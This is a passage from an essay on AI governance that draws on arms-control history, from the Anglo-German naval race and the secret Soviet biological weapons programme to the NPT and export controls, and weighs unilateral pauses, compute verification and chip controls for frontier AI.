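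Daley argues that the familiar problems of verification make one another worse in AI. More checking reveals more secrets, so governments restrict it, which leaves some uncertainty about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to that uncertainty and demand more checking. Better AI tools for analysing verification reports make cheating easier to detect, but they also let a rival learn more from the same data.

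Suppose a company reports only the start date, length and total computing of each training run. When it releases the model, a rival can compare the model's ability with the computing it took and learn how efficient the company's methods are. If the reports include electricity use minute by minute, the rival may also be able to tell when runs failed, how the company divides its chips between research and customers, and when the next release is due. A few years later, the rival could analyse the same reports again with better software. The company could not take the reports back, so it would have to guess in advance what future software might find.

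But detection can improve without exposing more secrets. Improved seismology would have let the United States monitor Soviet tests with fewer visits, and the instruments picked up almost nothing about the country besides the explosions. The neutron detectors and the chemical inspectors' software worked on the same principle. An AI agreement would benefit most from tools that check one narrow fact, such as whether a declared cluster exceeded its limit, and destroy the rest of the data on the spot. Both sides would have to trust the tool, but the host would worry that it was secretly sending out more data, and the inspectors would worry that the host had rigged it. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral third party as another way to protect secrets, but China has good reason to doubt that anyone would stay neutral, because the CIA had agents among the inspectors in Iraq.

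Daley's agreement also depends on neither country expecting a small lead to become permanent. A country that expected to win outright would be giving up part of its advantage, though one that was behind would welcome the warning. The agreement is therefore easiest to reach while both governments are unsure who will stay ahead. Some Americans want a longer lead before negotiating, but that would reduce the uncertainty.

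## When one side stops: naval rivalry, biological weapons and the end of the Cold War

A government can leave a race on its own, without a treaty or inspectors. It may stop because it cannot win, because it thinks the weapon is of little use, or because it no longer wants what the race was supposed to bring. Its rival may then stop too, carry on as before, or use the opportunity to get ahead. All of these happened in the twentieth century. The most alarming case is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew enormously after the United States had sincerely given up its own.

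### Germany turns from its fleet to its army

In 1898 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval office, set out to build a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, believing that Britain would then have to treat Germany as an equal. 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race* explains that British planners worried more about France and Russia until after 1906. But in 1908 Germany began ordering four new dreadnoughts a year, large warships of a type that had made older battleships obsolete. The next year, after a public scare, Britain ordered eight.

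Britain could afford the naval race more easily than Germany. Its government raised new taxes to pay for the ships, even though this caused a constitutional crisis. Germany had a smaller tax base and could borrow less, as Wikiwand's *Haldane Mission* notes, and from 1912 the anti-war Social Democrats were the largest party in its parliament. By 1911 the German navy cost more than half as much as the army, and the army's supporters wanted some of that money back.

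In February 1912 the British war secretary, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to seek a deal. Britain wanted Germany to build fewer ships, and Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war. Neither would accept the other's demand, and Tirpitz had enough influence to block any compromise the German chancellor might have made. In March Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, announced that Britain would keep 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany and would build two for every ship Germany added to its plans, so each addition would leave Germany one ship further behind.

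Tirpitz made a concession in February 1913, when he told a parliamentary committee that he could accept 16 British ships for every 10 German ones. Mental Floss attributes this to Churchill's repeated warnings, which Parliament had backed with money. That summer the German parliament approved the country's largest peacetime enlargement of its army. When war began in 1914, Germany had 26 dreadnoughts built or under construction, 58 per cent of Britain's 45.

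Germany had largely given up the naval race, and its relations with Britain improved for a while. But British naval spending reached a record in 1914, and the growing German army alarmed France and Russia, which enlarged their own. 1914-1918-online argues that losing the naval race fed a panic among German leaders about losing their place as a world power, and that without this panic they would not have taken such risks in July 1914. The argument is hard to prove, and many historians of the Royal Navy now think the German fleet mattered less to British policy than people used to believe. Even so, the argument gives the winner of a race a reason to care about what the loser does next.

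### Nixon ends the American biological weapons programme

The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War, and in the 1960s it tested live germs over the Pacific. In April 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed a review of these weapons because he expected public criticism, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. On 25 November President Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons but continue research on defences. The country destroyed its stocks over the next three years and let journalists watch.

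When Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme, the weapons probably worked but weren't needed. US nuclear weapons already deterred attack, and much poorer countries could have copied the biological ones. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that the country had more to lose than to gain by showing others how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Officials said the weapons were unpredictable, and germs do act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them. But Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that Nixon ended the programme just as it had finally succeeded after 25 years of work.

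Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons in July 1969. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, then helped the United States write the final text. According to a presentation at CISSM, a University of Maryland research centre (2013), the two countries removed the verification provisions and a ban on research from the British draft. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force since March 1975, forbids developing, making or keeping germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Scientists need the same germs to make vaccines, so whether a laboratory is breaking the rule depends largely on its purpose. A member that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

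American officials could accept a treaty without inspectors because they had already decided to give up biological weapons and did not expect to lose much if another country cheated.

### The secret Soviet programme

By the time the Soviet Union signed the convention, its leaders had approved what became the largest biological weapons programme in history. The country had worked on such weapons since 1928, using natural germs such as those that cause anthrax and plague. From about 1972, its scientists used genetic engineering to make germs that were deadlier or that antibiotics and vaccines could not stop. Other scientists worked on diseases of livestock and crops.

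Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories. Many of these belonged to Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. A plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had 20,000-litre fermenters. According to CISSM, the Soviet army stockpiled only natural strains, but engineered strains were tested and ready by 1990. The army probably based its small germ bombs on American designs that the Pentagon had made public.

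Each Biopreparat institute had two cover stories. Outsiders heard that it did civilian work, which was true of about 15 per cent of its activity, and many employees heard that it was researching defences. At Vector, an institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had the clearance to know that its purpose was to make weapons. Historians still don't know when or against whom the army meant to use the weapons.

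### Why Moscow went ahead

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes the decision mainly to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the small group that ruled the country, wanted money for modern biology. The Soviet Union was far behind in it because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that nobody in the leadership would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the older weapons programme since the 1950s, needed a reason to keep it. Some defence ministry officials thought germ weapons were pointless for a nuclear power, and Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case.

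Ovchinnikov and Smirnov could answer these sceptics that the Americans were still working on biological weapons in secret. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists the same thing. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited American germ warfare laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. He could see that the buildings he visited were being put to a new use, but no tour could rule out secret work at a university or a drug company.

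American intelligence officers made the suspicion worse. From about 1965 they used double agents to mislead the Soviet Union about American germ weapons, and after Nixon's announcement they spread the false story that a secret programme continued. The White House learned of this only in mid-1971, and the operation then ended. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the main history of the Soviet programme, call the operation "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating.

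The operation probably did not cause the Soviet decision. CISSM reports that none of the available Politburo papers mention it, and none of the former Soviet insiders historians interviewed had heard of it. Zilinskas is sure that the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the United States had stopped, though they may not have told others. Some Soviet officials also saw a chance to gain a weapon their rival had given up. False fears of American cheating seem to have helped people who wanted the programme for other reasons, because colleagues who doubted the threat could not disprove it.

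### How defectors exposed the programme

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The United States protested several times but couldn't prove otherwise, and the Soviet Union replied that such complaints were harming the Biological Weapons Convention.

Proof came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses Kremlin papers to describe the Soviet response. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said, and the foreign ministry backed down. On 14 May the British and American ambassadors protested in Moscow. The next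 day the Politburo member in charge of military industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, a misleading account of the programme.

Diplomats often knew they were passing on lies. When Kanatjan Alibekov, the deputy head of Biopreparat, delivered a draft reply to the protest, the deputy foreign minister told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." In August 1990 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. Alibekov defected in 1992 and became known in the West as Ken Alibek.

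After long negotiations, British and American experts made their first visits in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the violation and ordered an end to the programme. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but Russian officials used the promise of equal access to demand entry to American military laboratories abroad and never opened their own military institutes. After Vladimir Putin took over at the end of 1999, Russia went back to denying that the programme had existed.

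CISSM's first lesson is that a state can cheat successfully on a major arms treaty for 18 years if no one verifies compliance. Wasil and colleagues likewise blame the convention's reliance on members' self-reporting. Two details support them. In 1986 the Politburo first set a timetable for destroying its germ weapons, because it expected a future chemical weapons treaty to bring inspectors into Soviet factories. The visitors of 1991 learned something even though their hosts lied.

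Inspections would not have solved everything, because Soviet officials kept research going while they removed the stockpiles, and a research laboratory is easier to pass off as peaceful than a bomb factory. Between 1995 and 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it, partly to protect companies' secrets.

Nixon's decision to end the American biological weapons program still looks right for the United States. The Soviet program gave Moscow no advantage it could use, and American nuclear weapons would have deterred an attack in any case. But the Soviet program harmed other people, including those who died in the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, and brought the world close to having engineered plagues ready for war.

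### Gorbachev changes Soviet aims

The Soviet Union under Gorbachev gave up much more, and economic strain was only part of the reason. When he took power in March 1985, the economy was stagnating under very high military spending. In October 1986 he told the Politburo that a new arms race would be beyond the country's strength, a concern similar to Germany's in 1912. But Gorbachev's two predecessors had faced nearly the same economy and the same American build-up without making comparable concessions, and Soviet military spending did not start to fall until about 1989.

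Gorbachev had also come to think that the Soviet Union could not be secure while the United States felt threatened, and that neither could win a nuclear war. Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, argued publicly in February 1987 that Moscow should stop making missile cuts depend on limits to American missile defence. Gorbachev dropped that condition for intermediate-range missiles two weeks later, which made the INF Treaty possible. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 soldiers and 10,000 tanks without asking for anything in return. A 1990 treaty then limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks in Europe.

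The United States did not match every Soviet step. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing and invited the Americans to join him. He extended the halt several times and let American scientists place seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site, so nobody seriously doubted that testing had stopped. The Reagan administration kept testing despite this evidence because it wanted to develop new warheads, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

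Western pressure and Gorbachev's ideas probably both helped end the Cold War. Pressure made the old policy expensive, but it doesn't explain why Gorbachev chose to end the competition rather than continue it more cheaply. His concessions also had limits. According to CISSM, he told Western leaders that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons after his own officials had told him that it did.

### The withdrawals of 1991

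In August 1991 hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and the Soviet Union began to fall apart. Spread across its republics were thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same, and Gorbachev agreed on 5 October. By May 1992 Russian troops had brought all the tactical weapons in the other republics back to Russia.

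Sokov and Potter explain in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that small teams prepared the decision on both sides, and that Moscow's reasons closely matched Washington's. Soviet officials worried above all about losing control of weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. They would have had reason to bring these weapons home even without American action, but Bush's offer let them do so without appearing to retreat.

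The two governments moved this fast by leaving out verification, so nobody outside Russia knows exactly how many weapons it destroyed. Russia probably still has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads. The United States also kept a reserve of stored warheads for its naval cruise missiles until 2010, when it decided they were redundant.

### When rivals matched, ignored or exploited a stop

| Who stopped | Main reason | What it could still rely on | What the rival did |
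|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, battleships, 1912–13 | It could not win | Its army | Kept its lead and went on building |
| United States, biological weapons, 1969 | It had little need of them | Nuclear weapons | Signed a ban and secretly expanded |
| Soviet Union, nuclear testing, 1985 | Its aims had changed | Existing warheads | Continued testing |
| United States, tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | It feared the Soviet Union would lose control of its own | Long-range nuclear weapons | Made similar withdrawals within months |

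The Soviet Union quickly followed the United States in 1991 because it had its own reason to get rid of the same weapons. When a rival still wanted the weapon, it carried on even if it could see that the other side had stopped. The Soviet Union exploited the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons because it could work in secret and influential people there stood to gain from a bigger programme.

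In every case, the government that stopped had something else to protect it. Nixon could give up biological weapons because the United States kept its nuclear missiles. This is probably the biggest difficulty for anyone who hopes that a country will give up frontier AI unilaterally.

### What would make an AI leader stop

A company that has fallen behind in AI might leave the race as Germany did, because it has better uses for its money. This would do little to slow the other companies, which would still be competing with each other.

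A leader needs a stronger reason to stop. Suppose it thinks the chance of disaster is *a* if everyone keeps racing, *b* if it stops and its rivals continue, and *c* if they all stop. Let *q* be the chance that the rivals follow its example. Stopping lowers the risk if *q* is greater than (*b* − *a*)/(*b* − *c*). If *a* is 20 per cent, *b* is 25 and *c* is 5, *q* must be above 25 per cent. If the rivals are so careless that *b* is 40 per cent, *q* must be above about 57 per cent.

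People who disagree about whether to stop alone often disagree about *b*, which will be high if the leader is unusually careful. Stopping could also tighten the race among those who remain. On the index that puts Anthropic three points ahead of OpenAI, OpenAI is two points ahead of Google. If Anthropic left, OpenAI would lead by two points instead of three, which would leave it slightly less room for caution in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

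But *b* could also be lower than *a*, because rivals learn from the leader. CISSM notes that Soviet genetic engineers followed lines of research already visible in the American programme before 1969, and the US government accuses Chinese developers of training their models on the output of American ones. If followers depend heavily on the leader, they will slow down when it stops. Stopping would then reduce the danger even if no rival chose to stop too.

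Reducing the danger may not be enough to persuade a government to stop alone if it also fears defeat. If its leaders think AI will be important but not decisive, they can rely on nuclear weapons, as Nixon did when he gave up biological weapons. If they expect superintelligence to make nuclear weapons useless, they have no such fallback. That expectation makes AI seem most worth stopping, but it also makes stopping alone most frightening. Companies also differ in whether they have a fallback. Google could survive on its advertising business, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling AI models.

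### How others could know

A battleship under construction was hard to hide, and seismometers could show that Soviet nuclear testing had stopped. It would be harder to tell whether a company had stopped developing more powerful AI, because its data centres would stay busy serving customers either way. Biopreparat's civilian work hid its weapons work in much the same way. Even if the company released no new models, it might still be developing them and keeping the best ones to itself.

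A company could make its promise more believable by taking steps that are hard to undo. It could lease its training chips to customers for several years, let its research staff leave for other work, or give outsiders access to its computing records. Insiders would probably be the best source of information about whether it was keeping the promise. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for so long partly because its scientists could not travel freely or change employers. American AI researchers often move between rival companies, so a large project would be harder to hide. A Chinese or American military project could restrict its staff much more tightly.

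### Whether cost or disappointment could end the contest

An earlier AI race ended because the results were disappointing. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers that could reason. The United States and Britain, afraid of falling behind, started large programmes of their own. Ordinary computers improved faster than the special Japanese machines, researchers didn't achieve the machine intelligence they had hoped for, and by 1993 all three programmes had ended without any negotiation.

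Today's models already do useful work, so the same thing is unlikely to happen for the same reason. Investors could still decide that the returns do not justify the spending. A financial crash would slow the largest training runs and drive some companies out. But it would also leave millions of chips for sale at low prices, and a government that thought AI was vital to its defence could keep funding it without expecting a profit. Germany cut back on battleships when its army needed the money more urgently. Other military needs now seem unlikely to draw money away from AI, since armed forces want AI for nearly everything else they do.

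### The argument over stopping alone

Speed is a large part of the case for unilateral restraint. Bush and Gorbachev exchanged promises on tactical weapons in eight days, while negotiators took nine years to complete START I. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for enemies to use unilateral steps. One side announces a small concession, carries it out whether or not the other side agrees, and invites a response. It then makes a larger concession if the other side reciprocates, or holds firm if the other side takes advantage. Each concession is small enough not to endanger the side making it.

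Restraint can also help the people in the rival country who want to stop. Smirnov's opponents in the Soviet defence ministry could cite Nixon's decision as evidence that germ weapons were not worth having. They might have been more persuasive if American spies had not been suggesting that they were. Chinese officials who doubt that their country should race for superintelligence would likewise have a stronger case if the United States visibly stopped racing.

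Opponents of stopping unilaterally can answer that the United States completely and sincerely ended its biological weapons programme, and the Soviet Union responded with the largest one ever. Sakharov believed that Stalin would have responded in much the same way to American restraint over the hydrogen bomb. A secret lead in AI could also be worth far more than a secret stock of anthrax. The developers most willing to stop will usually be those most worried about safety. If they stop, less worried developers will lead the field, and the careful ones will lose customers, researchers and influence over the rules.

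These objections are convincing against an indefinite halt by the leader with no checks, but weaker against a short, specific one. A government could forbid its companies to let AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement, invite foreign observers, and say that it would lift the ban after three months unless its rival took the same steps. A single company could hardly risk such a pause when the top score on a leading index can rise by seven points within weeks. But if the United States is about eight months ahead of China, it could wait three months for an answer and probably still be in front.

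## Restricting supply: nuclear non-proliferation and export controls

In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union would not give up their own nuclear weapons, but they agreed that hardly any other country should have them. The leaders of a race can often cooperate in this way while still competing, because a newcomer would threaten them all and together they may control most of what it needs to buy. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster is less likely with two bitter rivals than with five, but the risk can still be high because the two are racing each other.

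### The bargain of 1968

By 1960, trade in civilian nuclear technology was spreading the means to make a bomb. The United States had offered other countries reactors and training since President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. According to AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*, American and Soviet suppliers competed to sell nuclear power to developing countries. Carl Robichaud, who helps run the nuclear programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons from the 1950s on. Sweden, Canada and Australia were among the first.

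The superpowers began serious negotiations in 1965 on what became the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty divides its members into two classes. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons but must not help anyone else get them. Every other member promises never to acquire any and lets inspectors check its nuclear material. In return, these members can expect help with civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate "in good faith" to end the arms race and disarm, though the treaty sets no deadline.

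Few countries would have accepted such an unequal deal on its merits alone. Coe and Vaynman argued in 2015 that the two superpowers colluded, each using its power over weaker countries to get them to join. The United States renewed its promises to defend allies that went without the bomb, which gave those allies less need for one and more to lose by building one. The Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in eastern Europe.

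The superpowers did not show the same restraint. Their combined arsenal grew from roughly 39,000 nuclear warheads when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature to more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s.

### Inspectors and suppliers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections, known as safeguards. A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors weigh and sample it, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with the country's records. They aim to notice quickly if enough material for a bomb goes missing. The agency sets that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the form of uranium that bombs need.

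Such an audit can easily miss a factory the government never declared. In the early 1990s the agency discovered that Iraq had a secret weapons programme and that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. It responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and quicker access to more places. About 140 countries have accepted the protocol, which is voluntary.

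The IAEA also cannot punish anyone. Its board of 35 countries can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear powers each have a veto. Wasil and colleagues note that 13 of the board's seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, so those with the most to inspect have a large say in how the agency carries out inspections.

In May 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The Central Intelligence Agency thought ten more countries might follow. The main exporters, including the Soviet Union, began meeting privately in London and agreed not to sell certain equipment unless the buyer accepted safeguards. They also promised restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. The group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

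Exporters needed a cartel because a buyer refused by one could turn to another. France, for example, had agreed to sell plutonium plants to both South Korea and Pakistan. Under American pressure, South Korea cancelled its order in 1976 and France backed out of the Pakistani one in 1978. South Korea depended on American troops and gave up. Pakistan had fewer such ties and was already working on enrichment, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Its agents bought parts from European firms, and it tested bombs in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The cartel made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, which was enough to stop only hesitant governments.

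### Kennedy's 25 and today's nine

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, while Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

Kennedy had relied on a secret study that named eight countries as possible new nuclear powers by 1973. China and Israel had the bomb by then, and India and South Africa got it later. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did, although all four had the scientists and industry to build it. Forecasters had mostly asked which countries could build a bomb and assumed that those that could would. As Robichaud writes in Asterisk, most countries weighed the costs and benefits and decided against building one.

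The difference between 25 and nine therefore doesn't measure the treaty's effect. Comparing members with non-members can also mislead, because the countries least interested in the bomb were the most willing to sign. For example, imagine that 20 countries out of 100 are tempted to build a bomb, and that half of those 20 start a programme whether or not they sign. All 80 uninterested countries join the treaty, and so do 10 of the tempted ones. If five of those 10 start programmes, so do five of the 10 non-members. The rate is then nine times higher among non-members (five in 10, compared with five in 90), even though the treaty has had no effect.

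Political scientists have tried to separate the treaty's effect from this selection. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found in 2007 that members were less likely to start weapons programmes, but that the treaty had not reduced the spread of nuclear weapons worldwide. In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu accounted for each government's general willingness to join treaties, and still found that NPT members were less likely to seek the bomb. Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that the threat of American sanctions was more effective than it appeared. Countries that depended on the United States rarely started programmes after the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible, so the best-known sanctions were imposed on countries with little to lose.

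The treaty probably had some effect of its own, but nobody has measured it precisely. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so judging one or two of them differently can change a statistical result. The treaty, alliances and sanctions also reinforced each other. Having a rule against building nuclear weapons made it easier for American officials to threaten South Korea, and the rule was more effective because the United States was ready to enforce it.

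### North Korea leaves and Iran shuts out inspectors

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its plutonium did not match its declaration, and the next year it gave the three months' notice required to withdraw from the treaty. It suspended the notice with one day left, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two civilian reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea gave one day's notice of withdrawal, since it had already served the rest. It tested a bomb in October 2006 and has kept its nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. Perry World House (2026) finds that the country shows no interest in slowing its development of missiles and other means of delivering them.

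North Korea exploited the weakest point of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is that a member can build up nuclear skills and equipment under safeguards, then leave and use them to make weapons. Its withdrawal gave other countries more than three years' warning before its first nuclear test, but they did not agree on how to use that time.

Iran has stayed in the treaty. In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work. Under sanctions, Iran accepted tight limits and close inspection in a 2015 agreement. The United States withdrew from that agreement in 2018, though IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying, and Iran gradually stopped keeping to the limits. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched a little further.

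Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and more strikes hit nuclear facilities in the war that began in February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors return to the sites bombed in 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now cannot establish how much uranium Iran has, how enriched it is or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The agency is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it has never inspected, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

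The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but the rest of the world now knows less about what remains. Similarly, after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq responded with a larger and more secret programme.

### The failed conference of 2026

NPT members review the treaty about every five years. The conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to finish without an agreed statement. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a line that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the line and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites.

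The conference president had already cut the draft heavily in search of a compromise. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the final version dropped references to North Korea, a successor to New START and the growth of nuclear arsenals. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blames the five recognised nuclear powers, which resisted serious talks about disarming.

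The members' legal obligations did not change. The treaty has 191 members and has been in force for 56 years, much longer than any of the limits on battleships or missiles lasted. But the nuclear powers have neglected their side of the bargain for decades, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned them not to assume that countries without the bomb would keep honoring theirs.

### Western controls on the Soviet bloc

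In 1949 the United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members agreed on lists of restricted goods, and any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item.

The Soviet Union evaded CoCom controls by copying, stealing and smuggling technology. It based its main family of computers on IBM's System/360. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg illegally supplied it with machines and software for making quieter submarine propellers. In 1987 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that the controls cost the American economy about $9 billion a year.

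Soviet computing stayed well behind the West's, though central planning was probably as much a cause as CoCom's export controls. The Soviet Union still matched the United States in nuclear missiles. CoCom may have made Soviet weapons less accurate and more expensive, but the arms race continued until Gorbachev changed Soviet policy.

CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members share information and agree on lists of sensitive goods, but each decides for itself what to export. Changing a list requires consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates. CoCom worked better because its members all feared the Soviet Union, which was not a member.

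### Enriched uranium and AI chips

American controls on AI chips resemble CoCom more than the NPT because they target the main rival. The United States first restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration added a "diffusion rule" that sorted countries into three tiers and capped sales to the middle one. The Trump administration dropped it that May. Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised keeping some form of tiers, with better terms for partners such as India and more effort against smuggling. It warned that American companies would lose large foreign markets if controls were too strict.

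That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. His administration tightened access again just before the Shenzhen meeting. Such reversals give China a strong reason to build its own chips and leave it unsure what it would gain by cooperating.

Supporters of export controls on AI chips often compare the chips to enriched uranium, because both are hard to make and essential to the product that governments worry about.

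| | Enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | About 25 kg of uranium-235 for a bomb | About 32,000 Nvidia H100s for three months, for a training run of 10^26 operations |
| Suppliers | A few enrichment companies, mostly state-owned | One main manufacturer, which relies on one maker of machines |
| Ordinary uses | Few at weapons grade | Very many |
| Ease of detection | Leaves traces that inspectors can pick up on a cloth | Large data centres are visible, but single chips are not |
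| Change in the amount needed | Slow | About sixfold less computing a year for a given ability |
| Copying the product | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone who has a trained model can copy it |

The supply of chips is at least as concentrated as the supply of uranium. According to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), the United States and its democratic allies hold more than 90 per cent of the supply chain by value. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to make the best ones. Chips also go out of date within a few years, while uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions of years, so a country that has lost its chip suppliers has to keep finding new chips elsewhere.

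Chips are easier to smuggle than nuclear material because they are not radioactive and have many legitimate buyers. In 2025, researchers at CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s in one place, they could carry out four of the training runs in the table at once. A nuclear inspector who missed enough uranium for four bombs would have failed badly, but 140,000 chips are only about a tenth of what the four largest American cloud companies bought that year.

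China is also learning to do without foreign chips. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. By the end of 2025 Chinese engineers had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet produced a working chip. Meituan used Chinese chips to train its strong model of June 2026. The controls have not kept Chinese companies out of the race, but they are probably limiting how many large experiments those companies can run and how many customers they can serve, since the United States still has far more AI computing power than China.

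*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, finds that controls on dangerous AI abilities can weaken without any change in policy. This can happen to chip controls even if nobody smuggles chips, because the computing needed for a given ability falls over time. If a control triples the price of computing for some group, and the computing needed for a dangerous ability falls sixfold a year, the fall offsets the higher price in about seven months. Sytsma concludes that export controls can buy time but may not contain a technology permanently, and that raising costs matters most for those who can barely afford the technology. Nuclear history fits these conclusions, as South Korea was stopped and Pakistan was delayed. Uranium enrichment also became easier, as centrifuges replaced plants that used dozens of times as much electricity, but that change took decades.

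Copying is even harder to control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, chip controls can't stop the model from spreading, although people still need chips to run it. Because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, anyone might be able to download a model with a dangerous ability soon after that ability first appears.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the controls. If they are meant to limit the number of companies and countries at the frontier, keeping a rival several months behind is a partial success. If they are meant to keep criminals from getting a model that can help design a pathogen, they only delay the danger by those months, which is useful if governments use the time to work on vaccines, screening of DNA orders and better computer security.

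### Chips for Peace and an atomic agency for AI

O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, proposes turning control over chips into something more like the bargain of 1968. Members of "Chips for Peace" would make three commitments:

1. They would regulate their own frontier AI to prevent catastrophes.
2. They would share the benefits widely, especially with poorer countries.
3. They would deny chips, cloud computing and dangerous models to countries outside the agreement that might undercut it.

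An international body would set standards, and each member would apply them at home. Experts and other members would check compliance, and a member that broke the rules could lose access to AI hardware and software.

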